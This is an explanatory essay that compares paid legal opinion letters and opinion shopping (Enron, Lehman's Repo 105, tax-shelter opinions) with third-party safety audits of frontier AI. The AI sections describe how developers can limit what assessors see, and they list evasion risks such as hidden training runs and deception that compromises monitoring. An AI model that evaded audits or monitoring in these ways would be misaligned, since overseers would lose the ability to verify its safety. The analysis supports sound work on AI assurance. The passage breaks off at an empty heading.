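# Paid sign-off and opinion shopping in AI safety assurance: lessons from legal opinion letters

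## What are legal opinion letters and third-party AI safety attestations?

A legal opinion letter is a signed letter in which a law firm states a legal conclusion about a transaction, usually for someone other than its client to rely on. For instance, a bank about to lend to a company wants to know that the company exists, that it properly approved the loan and that a court would enforce the contract. The company's law firm confirms this in a letter to the bank. The firm that signs is called the opinion giver, and anyone who acts on the letter without having commissioned it is called a relying party.

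An AI safety attestation is a much newer kind of document than a legal opinion letter. In it, an outside person or organisation (the assessor) states whether an AI developer's safety claims, tests or controls are sound. Like an opinion letter, it lets people who cannot inspect something themselves act on the word of a specialist who has. It also has a similar weakness, because the party under examination often hires the specialist.

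### Why a deal may wait for a letter

Lenders, buyers of companies and underwriters of securities ask for opinion letters. They write the requirement into the contract so that they need not complete the deal until the letter arrives. *The Limits of Lawyering* (Schwarcz, 2005) explains the practice as a remedy for unequal information. The lender may have the same documents as the borrower's lawyers, but the lawyers can tell it what those documents mean in law. If the lawyers cannot sign, the lender learns that something is wrong and may withdraw. A letter also helps the lender's directors if the deal goes badly and they have to show that they took care.

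According to the outline of MCLE's training course for lawyers, *Third-Party Legal Opinions in Commercial Transactions*, opinion letters have become rarer in many kinds of deal. Financial transactions still depend heavily on them.

### Inside a specimen letter

The Boston Bar Association's *BBA Streamlined Form of Closing Opinion (2019 Update)* is a template opinion letter for a borrower's lawyers on an unsecured loan. The imaginary borrower is OpCo, a Massachusetts corporation whose parent and subsidiary are both Delaware corporations.

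The firm addresses the letter to each lender under the credit agreement. In two sentences, it says that it reviewed the documents and law it thought appropriate, and that for facts it relied "without independent verification" on certificates from public officials, the borrower's statements in the contract and what the borrower's officers told it.

In the numbered conclusions that follow, the law firm states that each company validly exists, has the power to sign the documents, and has approved and signed them, and that the documents bind it. The firm also concludes that signing does not violate the company's charter, any federal or Massachusetts statute, or any court order or contract on an agreed list, and that no required government approval is missing. Some firms add an unnumbered paragraph about pending lawsuits. They leave it unnumbered because it reports a fact rather than a legal judgement.

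The firm then limits what it has said. Bankruptcy law and general principles of fairness may override the contract. The letter covers only Massachusetts law, Delaware corporation law and federal law. A line beginning "We express no opinion as to" leaves room for further exceptions. The lenders may rely on the letter, but only for this loan. Someone who later buys the debt may also rely on it if the credit agreement permits the purchase. Anyone else needs the firm's written consent.

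If the contract chooses New York law, on which the Boston firm gives no opinion, the firm may include an optional clause stating that the contract would be enforceable if Massachusetts law governed it. That opinion is correct, but it doesn't cover whether the contract is enforceable under New York law, which the lender agreed to.

### How a correct letter can mislead

That clause is stated openly, and a lender's lawyers will know how to read it. Other gaps are harder to see. The American Bar Association and Working Group on Legal Opinions Foundation's *Statement of Opinion Practices* (2017), a committee text whose final version appeared in 2019, sets out the conventions for opinion letters. Under these conventions, an opinion expresses professional judgement and does not guarantee what a court will do. Lawyers may rely on facts from the client unless they have actual knowledge that the information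 is false or unreliable. Assumptions they state openly need not be true.

Lawyers should not base an opinion on a client's statement that amounts to the legal conclusion itself, and they should not give an opinion that they recognise will mislead the recipient. But the second rule covers only what the lawyers have noticed, so a client who hides an awkward fact from them can get a clean letter without anyone at the firm breaking a rule.

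A letter can also mislead people who never received it. Schwarcz's example is the true-sale opinion, in which a law firm concludes that a company has sold assets outright rather than pledged them as security for a loan. If a company transfers its customers' unpaid bills to a shell company, which raises money from investors against them, the letter gives those investors the firm's opinion on whether the bills would stay out of creditors' reach if the original company went bankrupt. Accountants then use the same letter to treat the transfer as a sale rather than a loan, so no debt appears on the original company's balance sheet. But the company may still have promised to cover some of the losses. Under the accounting rules that Schwarcz describes, it records that promise on its balance sheet only if a claim is "probable"; if a claim is only reasonably possible, the promise goes in a footnote.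 People who buy the company's own securities may therefore think the business is sounder than it is.

Schwarcz mostly blames investors who skip the footnotes. That conclusion needs some caution because Schwarcz assumes such letters are technically correct, citing an e-mail from a partner in the structured-finance business, and discloses being a consultant and possible expert witness in a case about them. Whoever is to blame, a sound answer to a bankruptcy question was used to answer a question about debt, for which it was poorly suited.

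True-sale letters also differ in form from the Boston specimen. The specimen contains plain opinions, which state a conclusion in a sentence without argument because the law leaves little room for doubt. Where court decisions conflict, as they do on true sales, the firm writes a reasoned opinion, which works through the cases before reaching a conclusion. In Schwarcz's experience, a typical one fills 40 to 60 single-spaced pages. The use of a reasoned opinion is itself a warning that the law is uncertain, but a reader who turns straight to the conclusion will miss it.

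The opinion giver has stronger duties to its client than to the party relying on the letter. It works for the client and must keep the client's confidences. It owes the relying party good faith, customary care and an opinion that it doesn't recognise as misleading. Under the conventions that the American Bar Association and Working Group on Legal Opinions Foundation recorded, it need not update the letter after its date, and it does not ordinarily disclose a financial interest in the client. If an honest letter would reveal something the client wants kept secret, the lawyers cannot warn the relying party, and they should not give the opinion unless the client consents.

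### The gatekeeper idea

That power to refuse makes the opinion giver a gatekeeper, a professional whose approval a transaction needs and whose reputation is meant to back it. *Understanding Enron* (2002), by the Columbia law professor John Coffee, uses the collapse of the energy company Enron to explain when gatekeepers fail. Auditors, securities analysts and lawyers put their "reputational capital" behind information that investors cannot easily check. This works as long as gatekeepers would lose more than they gain from a bad approval. Coffee argued that during the 1990s they stood to lose less and gain more by going along with managers than they had before.

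In an interview with Multinational Monitor (2002), Coffee illustrated the argument with rough numbers. An audit firm of twenty or thirty years earlier might have had 1,000 clients, each providing between 0.1% and 1% of the firm's revenue. Only an irrational firm would have risked its reputation to please one of them. In its last year with Enron, the auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $27 million from auditing and $28 million from advice, and could hope for the advisory work to keep growing. Changes in the law had also made auditors harder to sue. Coffee pointed to corporate earnings restatements, which rose from 158 in 1998 to 233 in 2000, as a likely symptom. The rise fits the theory, but it could also have had other causes, such as more complicated accounts.

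Coffee's figures concern auditors, and lawyers are a less obvious case. *The Attorney as Gatekeeper*, Coffee's reply to critics who thought lawyers ill suited to be gatekeepers, argues that securities lawyers can and do perform a limited version of the role. Lawyers also face the incentive problem. Even Schwarcz, who defends true-sale letters, concedes that a firm that withheld one would risk being fired or not rehired.

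A refusal protects nobody if the client can get approval another way. Opinion shopping means seeking out, or pressing for, the checker, scope or wording that yields the wanted conclusion, without disclosing the rest. The obvious method is to change law firms. As the specimen letter shows, a client can also do it less visibly, by having the firm add an assumption or check fewer contracts, and the letter still carries the same signature. Firms also negotiate wording for reasons other than shopping, such as adding qualifications to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a qualification that the reader can see and understand does no harm. Negotiation becomes a problem when the relying party cannot tell what the client asked for and didn't get.

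### What an AI assessor can attest to

"The assessor approved it" can mean at least three things in AI, and they support very different conclusions.

An assessor may test a model by giving it tasks or attacking its safeguards. The assessor then records, for example, whether the model can help with a cyberattack or whether it keeps refusing when a user persists. The result concerns one model under particular conditions.

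An assessor may instead audit whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the policy that names the dangerous capabilities the developer will look for and the protections it will apply if it finds them. The assessor mostly uses records and interviews to check whether the developer ran the tests it promised and followed its own rule for release.

Or the assessor may judge whether the framework is adequate, meaning that its thresholds and protections would keep the risk acceptable if the company followed them perfectly. This requires a standard from outside the company, because a developer judged only against its own framework can pass a compliance audit by promising very little.

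The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, divides the work differently. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirming the developer's own evaluations, testing the model by independent methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise need not produce an attestation. Confirmation can come close to a judgement of adequacy, as when a reviewer asks whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology. But the reviewer works within the developer's framework and does not propose a different one.

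*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) puts all three kinds of work under one heading. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true. The relevant standards include the company's policies, regulations and industry best practice. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. Some of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the market they propose.

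The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate how far an audit's conclusion can be trusted. The paper describes the costs as having "very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and access | What the assessor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; ability to query several versions of a system, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
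| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

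Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-1, the assessor takes the company's statements largely at face value, as an opinion giver does with the facts its client provides. Brundage and colleagues don't require someone other than the developer to pay the assessor until AAL-3.

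AI safety attestations have their own version of the true-sale problem. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a finding that is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. A developer may submit its best-behaved model while running a riskier one internally, or loosen a filter after the test. A model that behaves safely in a chat window may cause harm once engineers connect it to tools and let it work alone. Strong protection of the public product is little use if thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded server. None of this requires bad faith, but a developer that chooses what the assessor sees can shop for a favorable opinion just by limiting the scope. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies "shopping for favorable auditors".

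| Part | Opinion letter on a loan | AI safety attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The lenders | The developer's board, sometimes a regulator; perhaps a redacted version for the public |
| Material reviewed | Loan documents and the relevant law | Model versions, test results, safety documents |
| Facts assumed | Officers' certificates | The company's account of its training and internal practice |
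| Conclusion | The contract is valid, binding and enforceable | For example, no sign of a given dangerous capability, or the company followed its release rule |
| Qualifications | Bankruptcy, fairness, other states' laws | Time, access, test methods, systems left out |
| Limits on reliance | Named lenders, one loan | The system and date tested, and the changes that would void the finding |

Legal opinions and AI safety attestations differ most in the standards behind their conclusions. A plain legal opinion rests on settled law and on customs that lawyers on both sides share, so a second competent firm should reach the same answer. AI safety testing lacks comparable standards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in August 2025 that the lack of technical standards made assessors' results difficult to compare. An assessor under pressure to use an easier test therefore has no agreed rule to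 cite in refusing, and an outsider will struggle to show that the easier test was wrong.

AI findings also go out of date faster. A legal opinion applies as of the letter's date, and the law on corporate signatures rarely changes soon afterwards, whereas a model update can make a test result misleading within days. Refusing to sign also has less effect in AI assessment than in lending, where a law firm's refusal can hold up a loan. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, developers took part in outside assessment voluntarily and could substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. Under those terms, a developer could release a model even if an assessor refused to sign.

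## How did Enron and Lehman Brothers get the opinions they wanted?

Enron and the investment bank Lehman Brothers both kept borrowed money from appearing as debt in their accounts by recording loans as sales. Each needed a law firm's letter to support the sales. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 and Lehman in September 2008. In each case the bankruptcy court appointed an examiner to investigate, and the examiners' reports are the main evidence of how the companies got their letters.

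### Why an accounting rule called for a lawyer

Both companies used SFAS 140, an American accounting standard from 2000. The Lehman examiner's *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) explains that a company that transferred a financial asset could record a sale only if it gave up control, which meant meeting three conditions. It had to put the asset beyond the reach of its own creditors, even if it went bankrupt. The recipient had to be free to pledge or exchange the asset. And the company could not keep effective control in some other way, such as through an agreement that both entitled and obliged it to buy the asset back before it matured.

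Whether creditors can reach an asset is a legal question, and official guidance warned auditors that a legal opinion would usually be the only persuasive evidence on it. Schwarcz notes that an earlier standard required accountants to judge for themselves whether a company had sold its assets. Under SFAS 140, they could in practice use the lawyers' opinion instead of their own. But a true-sale letter covers only the bankruptcy condition, so someone still had to check the other two conditions.

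The bankruptcy condition alone was difficult to meet. In *Enron*, a set of readings for law students, Baird and Picker (2002) explain why investors want a real sale. If investors have only lent against a company's unpaid customer bills and the company fails, the court may let it keep spending the money it collects on those bills, and the investors may wait years for repayment.

The steelmaker LTV had transferred its customers' unpaid bills to a subsidiary, which borrowed $270 million against them. On paper, this was a sale. In 2001, after LTV went bankrupt, a judge let it use the money from those bills for the time being and left the question of whether the sale was genuine for a later hearing. The judge also saw "an element of sophistry" in the idea that LTV had no interest left in what its own workers had made. The ruling gave a careful law firm good reason to hesitate before signing a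 true-sale opinion, which states that such a transfer is a genuine sale.

### Enron's weaker letters

In its deals under SFAS 140, Enron typically moved a hard-to-sell asset to a special-purpose entity, a company set up just for the deal. The entity raised money and passed it to Enron, which recorded a sale. But Enron kept control of the asset and took on liability for the entity's debt.

According to the ABA Journal's *Enron Lawyers in the Hot Seat*, the Enron examiner, Neal Batson, found that the company's complex structures had simple aims. Enron wanted to borrow without recording debt and to report the loan money as cash from its ordinary operations. This mattered to Enron because, as Schwarcz explains in a 2002 essay, more debt could have hurt its credit rating and so its credibility as an energy trader.

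Batson judged the lawyers' willingness to give certain opinions "crucial" to completing these deals. Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, sometimes supplied a "true issuance" opinion instead of the more rigorous true-sale opinion, despite questions about whether the weaker opinion could support the accounting Enron wanted. Enron then had a signed letter from a leading firm. Because the two opinions had similar names, only a reader who knew the difference would have seen a problem.

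A full true-sale opinion did not guarantee sound accounts. Vinson & Elkins gave one for a deal in Enron's forest-products business, and Enron used it to record a $20 million gain. Batson thought the deal had no valid business purpose. The legal conclusion may still have been correct, because a transaction can be a true sale without having a business purpose.

Another firm, Andrews & Kurth, gave at least 24 opinions on the SFAS 140 deals. Batson criticized it more severely, writing that a court could find that the firm knew that Enron still controlled many of the assets in practice and that Enron was making the transfers to produce misleading accounts.

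Batson was identifying claims with enough evidence to go before a jury, not making findings of malpractice. John Villa, the lawyer for Vinson & Elkins, stressed that doing so meant ignoring any evidence on the other side. Vinson & Elkins denied wrongdoing when shareholders sued it. The lawyer for Andrews & Kurth called the criticisms "unfounded" and said they "fall well short of proof". Batson's team heard from about 300 witnesses over 18 months, so its account deserves weight, but it is still one investigator's view of what a jury might accept.

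Batson also criticised Vinson & Elkins for tax opinions that helped Enron book income from expected tax savings. When the whistle-blower Sherron Watkins raised concerns about Enron's deals, the company had Vinson & Elkins investigate, although the firm had worked on some of the deals itself. Batson faulted the firm for not fully disclosing its earlier work on them.

The Los Angeles Times' *Vinson & Elkins’ Turn in the Enron Spotlight* reported that Congressman James Greenwood wanted to know why a later inquiry, led by the Enron director William Powers, had found things that the law firm was "either unable or unwilling or not directed to discover". If the firm was not directed to discover them, Enron limited its findings by restricting what it was asked to investigate.

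### How Lehman turned a loan into a sale

Investment banks raise much of their short-term cash through repurchase agreements, or "repos". The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards for the same amount plus interest. In substance this is a secured loan, and Lehman told investors that it accounted for its repos as loans. Lenders protect themselves by asking for securities worth more than the cash, typically about 2% more in Lehman's case.

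In its Repo 105 deals, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. (A version for shares, Repo 108, used $108, and the totals below include it.) Lehman used the same contracts as for ordinary repos and largely the same lenders, who did not usually ask for the extra securities. Lehman offered them to change how it could account for the deals. It reasoned that $100 would not pay for substantially all of the cost of replacing $105 of securities, so it no longer had an assured way of getting them back and had given up control under SFAS 140. This let it record a sale, with no debt for the cash it had to repay.

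Valukas illustrates the effect with a simplified balance sheet. An imaginary bank has $800 billion of assets and $27 billion of equity, the shareholders' own stake. It borrows $50 billion and uses the cash to pay off other debts. The example leaves out the small extra amount of securities.

| Step | Securities ($bn) | Cash ($bn) | Total assets ($bn) | Recorded debts and other liabilities ($bn) | Assets ÷ equity |
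|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before borrowing | 350 | 7.5 | 800 | 773 | 30 |
| Ordinary repo: cash arrives | 350 | 57.5 | 850 | 823 | 31 |
| Ordinary repo: cash pays off other debts | 350 | 7.5 | 800 | 773 | 30 |
| Repo 105: cash arrives | 300 | 57.5 | 800 | 773 | 30 |
| Repo 105: cash pays off other debts | 300 | 7.5 | 750 | 723 | 28 |

If a bank uses an ordinary repo to pay off $50 billion of old debt, it records $50 billion of new debt, so its reported debt doesn't change. With Repo 105, the bank still owes just as much but doesn't record the new debt, so it looks $50 billion smaller and less dependent on borrowing. Lehman usually kept the debt off its books for seven to ten days around the end of a quarter, when it had to report its figures. Then it borrowed again to buy back the securities and returned them to its balance sheet.

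From mid-2007, investors pressed banks to reduce their leverage, the ratio of assets to equity. Lehman's preferred measure, net leverage, left out certain assets and counted only tangible equity.

| End of quarter | Removed through Repo 105 | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
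| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

These differences were large by Lehman's own standard, which treated a change of 0.1 in net leverage as enough to justify reopening the books. Lehman also paid more for the money than it would have in an ordinary repo. Martin Kelly, a former financial controller at Lehman, told Valukas that the only motive was to shrink the balance sheet.

### The letter from London

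The extra securities dealt with the question of control, but Lehman still needed evidence that the securities were beyond its creditors' reach. It wrote in its accounting manual, "We generally cannot obtain a true sale opinion under U.S. law." Valukas found that no US law firm would provide one. Linklaters, a large London firm, gave the opinion under English law in 2001. Lehman had it updated in 2004 and 2006, but Valukas could locate only the May 2006 version.

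Linklaters addressed that letter to Lehman's London company and analysed repos made under a standard international contract governed by English law. It wrote that the letter was only for the London company's benefit and that nobody else should rely on it, though Lehman could give its auditors a copy for preparing its balance sheets. Linklaters did not mention SFAS 140 or any other American accounting rules. It also assumed that the securities were liquid, meaning that whoever received them could easily sell them and buy equivalent ones.

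When one of Lehman's American companies wanted to use Repo 105, it transferred its securities to the London company through an internal repo. The London company then did the Repo 105 deal with an outside lender. Lehman published a single set of accounts for the whole group, so a deal in London reduced the balance sheet that American investors saw.

Press reports such as Accountancy Age's *Lehman assets funnelled through UK-based arm* (2010) emphasised this detour, but a minority of the securities took it. American companies in the group supplied $8.3 billion of them at the end of November 2007, $14.9 billion in February 2008 and $13.6 billion in May 2008. The rest came from elsewhere in the group, but reached the same American accounts and depended on the same English opinion.

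Edward Grieb, another former financial controller, knew that Lehman could not get an American opinion and that its American companies were sending securities to London. Asked whether this had been a concern, he told Valukas, "I never linked the issues in my head." Kelly recalled discussing the lack of an American opinion with Ernst & Young, the group's American auditor. The firm reviewed Lehman's policy on Repo 105 but not the Linklaters letter on which the policy depended, apparently satisfied that a letter existed.

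Valukas's report focuses on Lehman's failure to tell investors about Repo 105 and does not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140. Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims against four senior executives over misleading financial reports, and against Ernst & Young for malpractice. He did not include Linklaters, and the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says* relayed a trade-press view that nothing suggested the firm had acted contrary to UK law.

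### Which kinds of shopping were these?

Neither case is a pure example of opinion shopping by changing law firms. Enron divided its work between Vinson & Elkins and Andrews & Kurth, but a company can use two firms without either having refused it anything. Lehman did go to a London firm after failing to get an American opinion, but to get a different answer it also had to change the law that the opinion covered. Clients are free to choose their lawyers, and this step was not unlawful by itself.

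Lehman is the clear case of shopping by jurisdiction. The English-law contracts were real, and an English firm was the right one to ask about them. Linklaters and the American firms may all have been correct, because whether a repo legally counts as a sale or a loan depends on the jurisdiction and the purpose of the question. Valukas cites a federal court in New York that treated a repo as a sale in one dispute, and a US Supreme Court decision that treated repos as loans for tax purposes. Lehman did harm by using the English opinion in its American accounts without telling investors about the deals.

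Both companies also got opinions on an easier question than the one that mattered, Enron with the true-issuance letters. Lehman's letter was a true-sale opinion, but it left open whether the deals qualified as sales under American accounting rules. Law firms may lawfully give narrow opinions, and the Boston specimen letter contains several. A client misuses a narrow opinion by presenting it as meeting a broader test, and the law firm shares the blame if it knows the client plans to do this.

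Convenient assumptions matter less here than one might expect. Linklaters' assumption that the securities in Repo 105 were liquid was mostly true. Lehman checked their liquidity only occasionally, and its staff found some that should not have been included, but most were government-type securities, and in a May 2008 check nearly 95% had investment-grade ratings. Enron may be the worse case, because if Andrews & Kurth knew who really controlled the assets, as Batson thought a court could find, it was not entitled to take Enron's word about them.

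### Should the lawyers have answered for the accounts?

Schwarcz argues that a law firm should be responsible only for correctly answering the legal question it was asked. A true-sale opinion answers a bankruptcy question and contains no accounting analysis. Accountants rely on these opinions, but in his view they remain responsible for the accounting. He also argues that raising money off the balance sheet is not wrong in itself, since such deals can move risks to parties better suited to hold them.

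Schwarcz's argument applies only if the lawyers neither know nor should know that their opinion will help an accounting fraud, though they may well know that it will help keep debt off the balance sheet. Linklaters appears to meet this condition. It expected auditors to see its letter, but Valukas found no evidence either way on whether the firm had helped design Repo 105. If Batson was right about Andrews & Kurth, that firm does not meet the condition.

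The law professor Susan Koniak took a much harsher view of the profession. In *Testimony of Prof. Susan P. Koniak*, Koniak (2002) told a Senate committee that lawyers behave as if they wore "magic caps" that put them beyond the law's reach. A trial lawyer can leave it to the court to judge the client, but a lawyer who helps a client complete a deal can't, because the point of that job is to understand what the client is doing and whether it is legal. Koniak also said that a lawyer who seems too quick to judge a client is likely to lose the work to someone more willing to believe that the client is right. She wanted lawyers to be liable for recklessly ignoring fraud as well as for knowingly assisting it.

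The testimony came before Batson's appointment and did not deal with true-sale letters in particular. In a 2003 article that Schwarcz cites, Koniak faulted the bar for opinions on deals that turned out to be accounting shams. Schwarcz and Koniak agree that lawyers should not knowingly help a fraud, but they differ over how hard lawyers must look for one. Schwarcz sets aside cases in which lawyers should have known, while Koniak thinks such cases are common because lawyers have every incentive not to find out.

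Enron fits Koniak's argument better than Lehman does. According to Batson, the warning signs at Enron were in the deals the lawyers were working on. At Lehman, the last known version of the Linklaters letter dates from May 2006. Until then, month-end use of Repo 105 had ranged from about $11 billion to $21 billion. It more than doubled later, when investors began to worry about leverage. A lawyer who asked searching questions in 2006 would have learned that Lehman was treating short-term loans as sales, which was reason enough to ask what investors knew. But the lawyer could not have seen the 2008 surge, and ordinarily had no duty to update the letter.

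In *Lehman Brothers*, Hansen (2010) goes further than Koniak and argues that a true-sale opinion issued to legitimise a sham may itself be a sham, and that its author should face the same penalties as the client. The English definition of a sham that Hansen uses fits Repo 105 poorly, because it requires the parties to intend their documents to give a false appearance of the legal rights between them. In Valukas's account, Lehman and its lenders exchanged securities and cash as their contracts provided, and the false impression came from Lehman's financial reports.

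These cases don't show how often opinion letters go wrong. Koniak lists earlier scandals involving respected law firms, including the computer-leasing company OPM and Lincoln Savings and Loan, but these too came to light because the companies failed. Schwarcz, relying on a practitioner's e-mail, says that most major law firms frequently issue true-sale opinions, and nearly all of those letters stay in private files. Batson's law firm billed about $75 million for the Enron reports, and solvent companies don't get that kind of examination, regardless of what opinions their lawyers signed.

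## How did tax opinions become a product, and what curbed the trade?

Tax opinions have a more public history than true-sale letters. In a tax opinion, a lawyer or accountant states how likely a court would be to uphold the tax treatment a client wants. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American firms sold these opinions in bulk to buyers of tax shelters, which are deals that people enter mainly to reduce their tax. Congress, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and federal prosecutors all investigated the trade, and together they documented how it worked and how much it earned.

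### Why a wrong opinion can be worth money

American taxpayers who underpay may owe a penalty as well as the missing tax. The U.S. Tax Court explained in *Derek W. Somogyi v. Commissioner* (2014) that the penalty is 20% of the underpayment if the cause was negligence or a substantial understatement of tax. Taxpayers can avoid it by showing that they had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. Under the Treasury rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), relying on a professional adviser, even one who was wrong, is enough if the reliance was reasonable in all the circumstances.

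Suppose a company uses a shelter to avoid $10 million of tax, and there is a one-in-four chance that the IRS will challenge it and win. If that happens, the company will owe the $10 million, interest and a $2 million penalty. An opinion that was certain to remove the penalty would save the company $500,000 on average (a quarter of $2 million), however poor its reasoning. With a weaker shelter and a one-in-two chance of losing, the same opinion would be worth $1 million. So the weaker the shelter, the more an opinion is worth, as long as it still removes the penalty.

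A lender who relies on a careless opinion letter may lose money, so the lender has reason to want a careful one. A tax shelter buyer, who both commissions the tax opinion and relies on it, has much less reason to care, because the public loses the tax if the opinion is wrong. The IRS may never see the letter unless it audits the buyer.

### "More likely than not", "should" and "will"

Tax advisers express their confidence in stock phrases. "More likely than not" means a better than even chance of winning. "Should" is stronger, and practitioners often take it to mean a chance of roughly 70% or more. "Will" means the adviser sees almost no risk, perhaps 5% or 10%. Only "more likely than not" has an exact meaning, so a client can press for a stronger word.

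For the shelters that the government watches most closely, the estimate must be based only on the legal merits. CCBJ's *How many tax opinions will you need* explains that the taxpayer may not count the chance that the IRS never examines the return (the "audit lottery") or the chance that it settles.

These estimates are hard to prove wrong. If a "should" opinion loses in court, the adviser can reply that three in ten such opinions might be expected to lose. A long record of results could show that an adviser was overconfident, but a firm that sells the same shelter to hundreds of people doesn't build one. Its letters all depend on the same legal argument, so after the firm has collected its fees, one court decision may defeat them all.

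### How firms sold opinions in bulk

In ordinary tax work, a client describes a planned deal and a lawyer researches it and bills for the time. In the shelter trade, a promoter designed the deal, then looked for people with large tax bills. A US Senate investigation that reported in 2005 described law firms supplying near-identical letters for these deals, using facts provided by the promoter. Some fees depended on the number of sales or the amount of tax saved. If a firm paid this way decided that the legal argument was bad, it would lose a whole line of business, not just one client.

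The accounting firm KPMG ran the largest tax scheme prosecutors had uncovered at the time. According to the Department of Justice, it produced more than $11 billion of phony tax losses over six years and earned at least $115 million in fees. KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million in return for a deferred prosecution, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). The firm also accepted an outside monitor and higher standards for its tax business, as Compliance Week's *Cutting Deals* reported.

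KPMG's payment was about four times the minimum estimate of its fees but less than a fifth of the tax its clients had avoided. The Department of Justice put that tax at $2.5 billion or more when it announced a wider indictment in October 2005. Prosecutors charged KPMG's former deputy chairman and several former heads of its tax practice. They also charged people in positions that should have acted as a check, including the former head of its Department of Professional Practice, a former in-house lawyer, and a former tax partner at a prominent national law firm.

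The law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist, which once employed more than 600 lawyers, shows how the trade could tempt a conventional firm. According to an account in LawFuel, its board voted unanimously to hire Paul Daugerdas, a tax lawyer who would give the firm a presence in Chicago. A board member recalled arguing that Daugerdas would be "profitable from day one" and that the hire was not very risky.

In March 2007 the law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist admitted that its lawyers had "developed and marketed fraudulent tax shelters, with fraudulent tax opinions". Taxgirl's *A Texas Style Meltdown* (2007), which quotes the statement, puts the number of buyers at an estimated 1,400 taxpayers. The firm agreed to pay a $76 million penalty and closed. Prosecutors did not charge the firm itself, under the terms that the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *U.S. Enters Non-Prosecution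 Agreement with Jenkens & Gilchrist* (2007).

Prosecutors charged some of Jenkens & Gilchrist's lawyers. The ABA Journal's *Three Ex-Jenkens Partners Indicted for Work on Questionable Tax Shelters* reported an allegation that Daugerdas had made $95.7 million in fees over four years, and that the seven people charged, not all of them from the firm, had made $180 million between them. Donna Guerin, another former partner, pleaded guilty. The court sentenced her to eight years in prison and ordered $190 million in restitution, according to the ABA Journal's *Ex-partner of Jenkens & Gilchrist gets 8 years in tax shelter case*.

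These figures complicate Coffee's account of gatekeepers, in which a firm protects its reputation because it has more to lose than to gain. If the indictment was right, one partner took in more than the firm's penalty, while hundreds of lawyers who had never written a shelter opinion lost their firm. The risk to a firm's reputation may not restrain the few lawyers who earn the fees, because they share the loss with everyone else at the firm.

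### Enron's tax opinions

Enron also bought tax opinions, but for large deals designed for one company. It wanted the opinions for more than protection from penalties. Its tax department had annual revenue targets and used complicated deals to record projected tax savings as accounting income immediately. Batson's second report examined 11 of these deals. According to Law Journal Newsletters, they produced nearly $887 million of Enron's reported net income between December 1995 and September 2001, and Enron expected them to produce nearly $1.8 billion in total.

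The Joint Committee on Taxation, a congressional committee with its own expert staff, also studied the deals. *Firms sweat it out as Joint Committee slams Enronitis*, an article by Vere-Jones, reports the committee's findings and what Enron paid for the opinions.

| Deal | Promoter | Opinion giver | Fee for opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steele | Bankers Trust | Akin Gump | $1 million |
| Teresa | Bankers Trust | King & Spalding | $1 million |
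| Cochise | Bankers Trust | McKee Nelson | $1.02 million |
| Tomas | Bankers Trust | Akin Gump | $814,000 |
| Apache | Chase Manhattan | Shearman & Sterling; Freshfields | $1.11 million; $300,000 |
| Condor | Deloitte & Touche | Vinson & Elkins | $1.2 million |
| Tammy I | Deloitte & Touche | Vinson & Elkins; Akin Gump | $699,000; $235,000 |

The opinions on these seven deals cost about $7.4 million. The same names recur because Enron "picked from the same small pool of outside advisers", according to the committee's report, as quoted in The Lawyer's *Congress slams Enron advisers over tax*. An adviser from the pool who was not working for Enron on a deal sometimes worked for the promoter. A client can shop for opinions this way without asking for a particular answer, because the few advisers it keeps hiring already know what it wants and hope to work on the next deal.

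Bankers Trust had hired Akin Gump to advise on the proposed structure before Enron hired the firm to give the opinion on Steele, so Akin Gump was judging a structure it had helped to develop. The firm said both clients had given informed consent. But neither client stood to lose from a generous opinion, and the IRS had no say in the arrangement.

Enron required opinions at the "should" level. Akin Gump gave one on a key tax position in Steele, but Batson concluded that the IRS would "more likely than not" reject that position. Batson also reported that Enron had paid $2 million for the opinions on Teresa and Cochise, both by William McKee, a leading expert on partnership tax. Batson called the Teresa conclusions "very aggressive" and wrote that no case directly supported a central theory of the Cochise opinion. McKee stood by both opinions and said that his firm had charged for Cochise by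 the hour. The specialists disagreed, and no court ruling settles the dispute.

The committee's criticism of how the lawyers handled facts is harder to dismiss. Many opinions depended on whether a deal had a business purpose apart from saving tax. Enron stated that its deals did, and the committee said its lawyers "did not bother to look beyond the representation". The conventions for opinion letters warn against relying on a client's statement that amounts to the legal conclusion, and a bare statement of business purpose comes close to that. The committee did not decide whether any adviser had broken the law, but it wanted the government to have a range of stiff sanctions for advisers who gave such opinions.

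### Making buyers and promoters report

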